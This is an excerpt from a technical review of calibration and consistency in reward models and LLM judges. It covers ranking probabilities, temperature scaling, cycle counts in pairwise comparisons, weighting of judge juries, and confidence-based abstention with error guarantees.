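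P(i comes first) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

Their appendix omits the exponentials from this formula. Applied to raw rewards, that version would give D in the running example a probability of −0.36, so the omission is presumably a notation error.

"Confidence Estimates for Rankings of Language Model Responses" pools all four predictions for every prompt and sorts them into ten bins, which makes the calibration error look small. Suppose a model always gives its top choice a probability of 0.90 and each of the other three responses 0.033, but its top choice is right only 70% of the time. Its probability for the top choice is too high by 0.20, but the pooled error is only 0.10 because three-quarters of the predictions are about the other responses. A model that gave every response a probability of 0.25 would have a pooled error of zero.

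Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, though a model can still do well on one measure and worse on the other. Among the categories, the link was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in Safety and Focus, while one small error can ruin a mathematical answer.

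The overall link between accuracy and calibration may have a simpler explanation. Suppose all reward models gave their top choice a probability of about 0.95. A model that was right 90% of the time would then be better calibrated than one that was right 60% of the time, even if neither could tell its good choices from its bad ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the same pattern on the first RewardBench. Across three models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and 90.9%, while calibration error fell from 26.7% to 10.6% and 5.2%. Correcting the scale of each model's rewards before comparing the models would show how much of the link remains.

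RewardBench 2 marks only the correct response, so it cannot be used to test whether the predicted probabilities of full rankings are calibrated. If A is correct, we can check the model's 58% chance that A comes first, but we have no ranking of B, C and D to compare with its predictions. Being correct is also different from being preferred by the next reader. If A is correct and 58% of readers prefer it, a reward model that predicts that percentage exactly will look underconfident.

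A better test would need complete human rankings of the four responses. One could label the responses by their predicted place and count how often raters give each of the 24 possible orders. An order with a predicted probability of 0.04 should appear about 40 times in 1,000 rankings, give or take six, so a prediction that was off by a factor of two would be easy to detect.

### Too many orders to check

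Preference datasets usually record which response won. Even a test on pairs can go wrong if it uses the model's probability for that response as its confidence. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that the recorded winner has by definition won every time, so only a model that gives every winner a probability of 1 could have zero error on such a test. This is another reason to enter each pair in both directions, as *RewardUQ* does.

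The main difficulty with longer lists is the number of possible orders. Ten responses can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Suppose a model assigns them all the same probability, but one order occurs once in every 1,000 rankings. The model underestimates that order's probability by a factor of more than 3,600, yet the absolute difference is only about 0.001. Expected calibration error averages such differences, so it approaches zero on long lists whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate. Thies and colleagues found this in their own results, where almost all models had low errors on orders of more than four items and high errors on orders of two or three.

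They tried counting only the most common orders, those that make up 95% of the observed rankings. On the film data, the error still stayed close to zero. Another option is a relative measure such as the Jeffreys divergence, to which an order with observed frequency p and predicted probability q contributes

(p − q) × log(p / q)

The order that the model underestimates 3,600-fold contributes 0.0082 to the divergence, about 40 times as much as a prediction of 0.50 for something that happens 51% of the time. The second error is ten times larger in absolute difference. However, the divergence becomes infinite if an order with a positive predicted probability never occurs, and nearly all orders of ten responses never occur, so it needs smoothing.

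For full distributions, Thies and colleagues use a smoothed estimate that compares each prediction with the outcomes of similar predictions. They also recommend testing pairs first, then three items, then four. An error above about 0.1 on pairs shows that the model is not calibrated for longer orders. A low error on pairs only means that longer orders are worth testing, as the table of six orders showed.

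### Confidence for each position

*EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence score to each place in a list of recommendations instead of estimating the probability of an order. A language model ranks 20 films, groceries or games for a user, exactly one of which the user chose next. Yan, Xu and colleagues object to a single score because 75% confidence in a list could reflect doubt about the last places, which hardly matters, or about the first.

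EviRank combines three signals from one run of the language model: how much better an item fits the user's history than the next item does, how narrowly the model's attention focuses on parts of the prompt, and how much the model's highest output probability changes between neighbouring places. A learned curve turns the combined signal into a confidence score. Training moves the score at the chosen item's place p towards 1/log₂(p + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

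Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not probabilities of being right. The target also depends only on an item's place in the list, so a method that gave every list the same scores (1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on) would match it perfectly without distinguishing a good list from a bad one. Any useful information has to come from the three signals and from a second part of the training, which rewards the method for moving the chosen item up.

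The confidence scores contain some information about which rankings are better. Yan and colleagues measured how often the more confident of two lists was also the better one, judged by its top five places, where chance would give 50%. With Qwen2.5 as the language model, EviRank reached 60% on films, 67% on groceries and 71% on games, compared with 59%, 65% and 63% for the best competing methods. With Llama 3, EviRank did slightly worse on groceries and games than asking the model how confident it was. Reranking with the confidence scores put the chosen film in the top five for 57% of users, up from 50%.

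### What one constant can repair

Many calibration errors come from the scale of the rewards. Temperature scaling corrects the scale by dividing every reward by the same positive constant T, chosen to make a set of held-out labels as probable as possible. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate T for each scoring model on 11,026 pairs and tests the result on 11,535 others.

The reward model with 100 comparisons in the earlier calibration example was overconfident. Treating each prediction as equal to its bin's average, the best T is about 2:

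| Comparisons | Prediction before | Prediction after | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The expected calibration error falls from 0.07 to 0.02, although the lowest bin, which was exactly right, is now slightly off. In the running example, the same T would lower A's chance of coming first from 0.58 to 0.42 and the probability of the exact order from 0.26 to 0.13.

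Recalibration may need few labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), recalibrating with 100 labels reduced a model's calibration error on individual reasoning steps from 0.073 to 0.011. A correction fitted on maths also worked in other subjects, except code. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which adds a second constant to shift the predictions up or down. With the scaling fitted on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs, its reward model had an error of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for an older model, ArmoRM.

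Dividing the rewards by a positive number never changes their order, so every ranking mistake remains. More flexible corrections can also fail to improve rankings in practice. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tried 17 of them on judge models' scores, and 14 significantly reduced the error, but the median Kendall correlation with human scores was 0.45 both before and after. For pairs, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the confidence values, so a developer who sends the least certain tenth of pairs to a stronger judge would send the same pairs with or without scaling.

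Correcting a bias can change the ranking of responses. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts rewards for the effect of response length, which improved RewardBench accuracy for nearly all of the 33 Bradley-Terry reward models tested.

A single constant also cannot correct errors in opposite directions. If a reward model is overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry, any T that helps with one makes the other worse. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied by prompt. Other papers fit several constants. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) uses one for each type of question, and *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns one for each group of values that may underlie a preference.

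The right constant may also depend on the length of the list. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines a small model that picks one option from a list. The model's published probabilities were too extreme with 11 or more options, where the right T was 4.2, and not extreme enough with three to five options, where it was below 1. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that a model of this kind had an average confidence of 94.7% on questions with twelve options but was right 72.2% of the time. A T of 4.3 cut the calibration error on those questions from 22.5 to 4.6 percentage points. A constant fitted on pairs of responses may therefore be wrong for probabilities that a response is the best of ten.

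Rescaling also cannot fix the Plackett-Luce formula. In the example where most raters say either A, B, C or C, B, A, the three rewards stay equal whatever T is, so the formula still gives B a one-in-three chance of coming first, although most raters put A or C first. Near-copies of a response cause a similar problem, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) analyses for models that choose among options. If two added copies of B lower A's chance of coming first from 0.58 to 0.41, a smaller T could restore A's chance to 0.58 but would make the model overconfident about every pair.

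Finally, a good correction can go out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward scores drift during reinforcement learning as the language model improves, so a correction fitted on its earlier responses no longer applies. Developers would have to keep refitting it on labels for newer responses.

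## Contradictory comparisons as a sign of doubt

Calibration tests and corrections need labels, usually from people, but a judge model's pairwise comparisons can be checked for contradictions without labels. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its answers form a cycle, and at least one must be wrong if a true order exists. Once the judge has compared every pair, the check needs no further comparisons. It doesn't work for reward models, or for judges that score responses one at a time, because sorting scores always gives a consistent order.

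### Counting cycles

A judge can answer the three comparisons among three responses in eight ways, two of which are cycles. Coin tosses therefore make 25% of triples cyclic on average. The share of cyclic triples is the simplest measure of contradiction, but its highest possible value depends on the number of responses. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith allowed for this in 1940 with the coefficient of consistence, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to judge models:

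coefficient = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of cyclic triples among n responses. T_max, the largest number possible, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cyclic triples and 0 when T equals T_max.

To find T, one only has to count wins. In a triple that isn't cyclic, exactly one response beats the other two, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cyclic ones. Four responses form four triples, of which at most two can be cyclic, and only four patterns of wins are possible:

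| Wins of the four responses | Cyclic triples | Coefficient | How often coin tosses produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 37.5% |

The two middle rows have the same coefficient, but only the cycle in the third row matters for best-of-N sampling, because it is among the three candidates for first place. In the second row, one response beats all the others, so the cycle doesn't affect the top choice.

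With four responses, a judge that tosses coins gets a perfect coefficient 37.5% of the time, so a perfect coefficient is weak evidence that a judge is good. A good judge also often produces cycles. One that picks each winner independently, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities from the running example, produces at least one cycle 32% of the time, although those probabilities come from a perfectly ordered set of rewards. This judge is therefore less than twice as likely as the coin-tossing judge to get a perfect coefficient. Longer lists are more informative, since coin tosses avoid cycles only 2.2% of the time with six responses and about once in 6,700 times with eight.

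The coefficient also depends on which comparison the judge gets wrong. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge makes one mistake. Putting B above A creates no cycle, because the comparisons still fit the order B, A, C, D. Putting C above A creates one cyclic triple, and putting D above A creates two, which lowers the coefficient to 0. Mistakes between neighbours, the most likely kind, therefore don't change the coefficient unless they combine with other mistakes. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that Kendall and Babington Smith's count has limited power to detect comparisons that don't fit a ranking model, and attributes this to its reliance on triples.

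### Thirty news articles

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for cycles document by document. They used 30 news articles and eight summaries of each from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four judge models compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria, including coherence and fluency.

| Judge model | Cyclic triples (coherence) | Documents with a cycle (coherence) | Cyclic triples in the worst document (coherence) | Documents with a cycle (fluency) |
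|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% | 53% |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that low averages hide widespread inconsistency. Some of the contrast is arithmetic. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were cyclic and they fell at random, about 36% of documents would contain at least one, close to the 33% for Llama. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in half of the documents, whereas a random spread would have reached about 90%. In its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, which gives a coefficient of 0.15. Coin tosses average 14 cyclic triples, so Mistral's choices on that article were no more consistent than chance.

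Gupta and Kumar repaired contradictory sets of comparisons by reversing the fewest answers needed to make them fit an order, then measured agreement with the human ranking on coherence by Kendall's τ. Compared with counting wins, repair raised τ from 0.57 to 0.64 for Llama, lowered it from 0.71 to 0.64 for GPT-4o mini, and left it at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.07 for Mistral. These figures appear to describe a single ranking of the eight summarisation systems per judge, in which one swapped pair changes τ by 0.07. If so, repair corrected the order of one pair for Llama and made one pair wrong for GPT-4o mini.

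We should expect this, because a cycle shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, and reversing the fewest answers is only a guess. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to choose documents for people to check. That seems a better use, but they don't compare the judges' accuracy on documents with and without cycles, which would test it directly.

The study used only 30 documents, so the difference between 33% and 50% could easily be chance. Its judge models were also well behind the best available by 2026. Gupta and Kumar don't report swapping the order in which the judge saw the two summaries. If every pair followed the same list order, a judge that always picked the first summary would look perfectly consistent, so position bias may have hidden some contradictions.

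### Close candidates and ties

Cycles should be more common when responses are close in quality, as near-ties make it easier for one answer to go the wrong way. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on prompts from AlpacaEval. They chose sets of three language models, A, B and C, with large or small differences in performance, and showed each pair of responses to the judge in both orders. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences among the three were contradictory:

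| Differences in performance | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when all three models were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself nearly as often as random choices would in every case, so its contradictions are weak evidence about the prompt. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its preferences changed when the order of the responses was swapped. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with showing the responses in a random order. Some contradictions remained even where position made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause.

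The contradictions largely averaged out over many prompts. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models by their overall win rates, they found no cycles. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a single fixed opponent, only 20% kept the same place whichever opponent was used. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking closer to human votes. With a correction for response length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

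Ties add another kind of contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that when ties are allowed, all four triples among four responses can be inconsistent, instead of at most two. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that ties caused most of the violations in their data. They add the judge's probabilities for each verdict (win, loss or tie) across both presentation orders and choose the most probable verdict. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, their framework cut the share of small sets of responses with a violation from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy also rose, but their measure counts a tie as an error whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties would raise measured accuracy even if only some of the new verdicts were right.

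A chain of ties need not be a mistake. Suppose three responses have qualities of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0, and the judge can't detect differences below 0.5. It will call both neighbouring pairs ties and correctly prefer the first response to the third. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found almost only this kind of violation when six judge models, including GPT-5.4 mini, ranked school texts and student essays. Tie chains made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, and strict cycles made up 0.0%. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped with the presentation order. A cycle needs three firm verdicts, so this rule removes many potential cycles, and better judges explain only part of the fall to zero.

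Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates on long answers of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It leaves out triples in which the same response wins the first two comparisons. These can never be cyclic, so leaving them out raises the reported rates, and choosing winners by coin toss would give a rate above 25%.

### How many answers would have to change

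Another way to measure contradiction is to count the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to judges' comparisons of six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges compared all 15 pairs of answers in both presentation orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one model.

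| Judge | Changes needed, easy set | Changes needed, hard set | Pairs with conflicting verdicts, hard set | Changes those pairs alone require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.09 | 4.08 | 25.0% | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.16 | 6.70 | 43.6% | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.41 | 8.87 | 57.3% | 8.60 |
| People | 2.24 | 6.52 | 33.2% | 4.98 |

The last column follows from the one before it, because when a judge gives conflicting verdicts on a pair after the answers swap places, at least one of those verdicts has to change. For the three judge models in the table, these conflicts account for more than 90% of the changes needed on the hard set. In practice, the measure therefore mostly reflects sensitivity to position rather than the consistency of the whole order. For people, the share is about three-quarters, but Feng and colleagues gave the two presentation orders to different people, so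 the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals.

If a true order exists, the smallest number of changes that removes every cycle is also a lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts, because correcting all the wrong verdicts would remove every cycle. The bound is weak for short lists. With four responses and one verdict per pair, reversing a single verdict is always enough to remove every cycle. The check can therefore prove at most one error in six verdicts, while a judge that answers at random makes three on average.

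The measure worked well for comparing judges. Across 13 judge models, its rank correlation with error rates was 0.88 on RewardBench 2 questions and 0.79 on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading responses. These results can help in choosing a judge, but they don't show that a particular judge's consistent rankings are more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the contradictions arise because judges change their criteria from pair to pair. They had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. This reduced conflicting verdicts by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%, so shifting criteria explain some of the problem, but most of it remained.

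### Weighting the members of a jury

When several judge models compare the same responses, the less reliable ones should count for less. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, learn how much weight to give each judge without human labels. Their formula has the same form as Khorasani and colleagues', but the noise level q belongs to the judge instead of the prompt:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ((rᵢ − rⱼ) / q_k)

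One judge's answers alone could not determine q, but the rewards r are the same for all judges, so the judges' noise levels can be compared.

The method fits the rewards and noise levels together, using the judges' probabilities. A judge gets a low q if its probabilities are decisive and fit the shared ranking, which gives it more influence on that ranking. Qian and colleagues used eight small open models to rank 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.505 with the learned noise levels. On a set of chatbot replies, the correlations were 0.546, 0.585 and 0.599. Most of the gain over averaging came from fitting a shared ranking, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model also does.

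The learned reliability, 1/q, had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles on the summaries but only 0.72 with agreement with human scores. Both correlations were calculated from eight judges, one of which was close to random. The cycle rates may also include conflicts between presentation orders. When each pair has a single winner, at most eight of the 20 triples in a set of six replies, or 0.40, can be cyclic, but Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for one criterion on sets of that size.

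Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, as in an ensemble of reward models, a shared bias can remain in the final ranking. If six of eight judges prefer longer responses, the other two judges' comparisons will fit the final ranking poorly, and the method may treat those two judges as noisy.

### Perfectly consistent and wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, because responses can be ordered by length. Its coefficient of consistence is 1 on every prompt, and its verdicts don't change when the responses swap places. Pokharel and colleagues note that their checks can't detect a judge with a consistent bias. A judge that picks a new random order for each run and answers every comparison from it also produces no cycles within a run, but its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next.

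Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measure agreement between repeated runs. They had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run. Running a judge again can reveal that an order is arbitrary, but it would not reveal the preference for length, which is the same every time.

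Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, study how to rank language models by their true average score using judges that score their answers. They prove that, in general, no amount of data from judges alone is enough to recover this ranking. With two score levels, such as pass and fail, it can be recovered if the judge treats every model alike and does better than chance. For example, if the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right with probability p gets a pass rate of 0.3 + 0.5p. This rises with p, so sorting by pass rate gives the true order even if the 80% and 30% are unknown. If judges may treat their own answers differently, two judges and at least four models are enough.

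With three or more levels, this breaks down. Suppose a judge gives two models these scores:

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if the judge is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Model Y | 35%, 50%, 15% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The harsh judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, and a 1 to half of those that deserve a 2. Under that judge, X's answers are really 40% ones and 60% threes, while Y's are 70% twos and 30% threes. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, but they imply opposite rankings of the models. Scoring more answers with the same judge would not help, and Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't solve the problem in general either.

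A judge that prefers longer answers can also rank models wrongly in the two-level case, because its error rates differ between models. Suppose it passes 80% of correct answers from either model, but passes 50% of incorrect answers from a long-winded model and 30% of those from a concise one. If the long-winded model is right 40% of the time and the concise one 60%, their pass rates are 62% and 60%, and the worse model ranks first.

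Vossler and colleagues respond by widening the intervals for each model's rank to allow for unknown judge quality. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rank for 56% of the models, while the wider intervals did so for 89%. On the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, the share rose from 37% to 74%. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but their width depends on prior assumptions about judges, and their coverage on Omni-MATH was still well below 95%.

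### Cycles as a guide to hard prompts

Even so, cycles can show which prompts are hard for a judge. GPT-4 Turbo's cycles doubled when the candidates were close, and Mistral's cycles were concentrated in a few articles. This works only for a judge that is usually consistent, because one that contradicts itself everywhere, like GPT-3.5 Turbo, produces cycles on easy and hard prompts alike.

Brocai and Becker object that cycles mostly flag pairs that hardly matter. In the running example, reversing the answer on B and C changes the log-likelihood of the comparisons by only 0.2, while reversing the answer on A and D changes it by 3.0. Contradictions are most common among pairs like B and C, where a mistake matters little. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the share of inconsistent triples had a rank correlation of −0.61 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant.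 Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict after a swap on only 22% of the school text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings were about equally accurate.

Consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality was a much better sign, with a correlation of 0.90. But Brocai and Becker used human ratings to decide which pairs were far apart, so this version of the check needs labels. A developer without labels could use the gaps in the judge's own fitted scores and look for contradictions that span several places, such as ranking A first but picking D over A. This would still miss a judge whose gaps are consistently wrong.

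The objection is weaker when a system has to rank four responses from the same model, because all the pairs may be close. In practice, a cycle among them then means that the judge's comparisons give no firm order. Like equal reward scores, the cycle doesn't show whether the responses are about equally good or the judge missed a clear difference.

### When a cycle is not a mistake

So far a cycle has counted as an error because a true order was supposed to exist. Preferences over several qualities can lack one. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

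| Quality | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that always picks the response that is better on most qualities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will do so every time, whatever the presentation order. Xu and colleagues suggest that something like this "rock-paper-scissors" pattern explains the cycles that remained after they had ruled out position bias. Feng and colleagues' result points to a related cause, since a judge that focuses on accuracy for one pair and brevity for the next can also produce a cycle.

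A cycle can also arise when a decision-maker's orders are each consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a decision-maker who holds several orders and draws one for each choice. If the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this account of language models' choices.

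Repeated comparisons can distinguish between these explanations. Answers that move towards 50:50 indicate a near-tie. If the preferences stay circular, one can add up the three probabilities around the cycle. Any single order satisfies at most two of the three preferences, so no mixture of orders can give a total above 2. The example above gives exactly 2. A mixture of orders could not explain three probabilities of 0.8, which add up to 2.4.

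Truly circular preferences are probably rare in people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites research that found that human choices, including moral ones, were transitive once the analysis allowed for random variation. But where repeated comparisons confirm a cycle, repairing it would replace a real preference with an arbitrary order. Leaving the three responses unranked would be more accurate, as would ranking them separately on accuracy, clarity and brevity and letting the user decide which matters most.

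## Judges that answer only when confident

A developer can have a judge model abstain when its verdict looks doubtful, for example because its comparisons form a cycle. This helps only if the remaining verdicts are more reliable. Several methods are designed to guarantee a minimum level of reliability in advance, and most of them work on pairs of responses.

### A guarantee for the accepted pairs

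In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a judge's verdict on a pair only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold λ. The user chooses a tolerable error rate α, and the method looks for a λ at which

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

"People" here means the majority of the annotators who labelled the pair. To find λ, the method uses a calibration set of pairs with human labels (500 in the main experiment). It starts with a very high threshold, counts the judge's errors among the accepted pairs, and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is at most α, the method lowers the threshold a little and tests again. It stops when the limit first exceeds α and keeps the previous threshold.

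The upper limit protects against a calibration set that has few errors by chance. Suppose α is 0.1 and the user allows a 10% chance, called δ, that the guarantee fails. Then 22 accepted pairs pass the test with no errors, and 200 pass with up to 14 errors (7%).

A good confidence measure lets the judge answer more often. Jung and colleagues found that the obvious measures were overconfident. On pairs from AlpacaEval, the probability that GPT-4 Turbo gave to its own verdict had a calibration error of 0.217, and the confidence it stated in words had an error of 0.215. Their alternative, simulated annotators, asks the judge for a verdict five times, each time after showing it five examples of a different person's choices. Confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict over the five runs. This reduced the calibration error to 0.095. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging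 over several prompts rather than from imitating real people, because examples with random labels still gave an error of 0.113.

The method works best if verdicts with higher confidence are more often right. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) argues that this may not hold in practice. It trains a separate confidence estimator, with a loss that penalises giving more confidence to a verdict that people reject than to one they share. The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is bad, because the method can end up with a threshold that is too low only if it accepts the first such threshold it tests, and the chance of that is at most δ. A bad measure makes the method stop early and accept fewer pairs.

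Jung and colleagues also arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral 7B passes the pairs it is unsure about to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which passes those it is also unsure about to GPT-4 Turbo. This resembles sending a reward model's uncertain pairs to a judge. With a target of 90% agreement on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the cascade accepted 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every judgment to which GPT-4 Turbo itself assigned a probability above 0.9 met the target in only 42.0% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80%, the cascade accepted 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models judged 88.1% of these.

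### Uncertainty from both presentation orders

Five runs per pair are expensive, and they do not correct for a judge that favours whichever response comes first. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, run the judge twice, once with each response in first place. They average the two probabilities that A is better, call the result p, and compute the uncertainty

s = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

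The uncertainty s is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first but 0.35 when A comes second. The average and the uncertainty are then both 0.65. If the judge gave 0.95 in both orders, the uncertainty would be 0.20. A judge that gives 0.65 in both orders also has an uncertainty of 0.65, so s does not distinguish position bias from a weak preference.

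SCOPE accepts verdicts with s below a threshold. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the calibration pairs satisfy

errors among accepted pairs ≤ α × number of accepted pairs − 1

With α = 0.1, SCOPE allows 19 errors among 200 accepted pairs, while Jung and colleagues' test allows 14. SCOPE can allow more because it guarantees an error rate of at most α only on average over calibration sets. In one experiment with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, the error rate among accepted pairs averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

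Even the average guarantee needs a condition that Badshah and colleagues leave out. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its uncertainty scores are pure noise. In about 11% of calibration sets, the judge will by chance be right on the ten pairs with the lowest scores, which is enough to satisfy the rule. It will then accept some new pairs and be wrong on 20% of them, twice the limit. The proof assumes that a new pair is interchangeable with the calibration pairs, although the threshold depends only on the calibration pairs. The problem should be small when the scores are informative and the calibration set is large, and the average error stayed below 10% in the main experiments.

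Those experiments used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, without ties. The next table compares confidence signals for one judge, Qwen2.5 14B. It gives the AUROC, here the chance that a random correct verdict gets more confidence than a random wrong one:

| Confidence signal | Runs per pair | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict, one order | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
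| Confidence stated in words | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Whether the two orders agree | 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Simulated annotators | 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SCOPE | 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The advantage of SCOPE's signal depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B, it beat the probability from a single response order by less than 0.01 on every benchmark. The comparison also puts simulated annotators at a disadvantage, because Badshah and colleagues used the share of five votes as the confidence, while Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities.

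With a 10% limit, the four judges accepted these shares of pairs:

| Judge | MT-Bench: error without abstention | Accepted | RewardBench: error without abstention | Accepted | Chatbot Arena: error without abstention | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
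| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

The error rate among accepted pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve cases. On MT-Bench, Jung and colleagues' test accepted only 17% to 23% of pairs with the same judges, but it gives a stronger guarantee, and its confidence, based on vote shares, could take only three values. SCOPE accepts few pairs when a judge's confidence does not separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and coding questions, it accepted 2.3% of pairs with Qwen2.5 7B and 11.4% with the 14B version.

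Bad calibration labels have the same effect. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%. With a tenth of the labels wrong, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect. In the running example, 27% of raters prefer B to A. If each label comes from one rater, no judge can match the labels on such pairs more than 73% of the time, so a judge with a 90% target should abstain even if it correctly predicts that most raters prefer A. A judge may therefore abstain because it can't predict which response most people prefer or because people disagree.

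### Three judges voting

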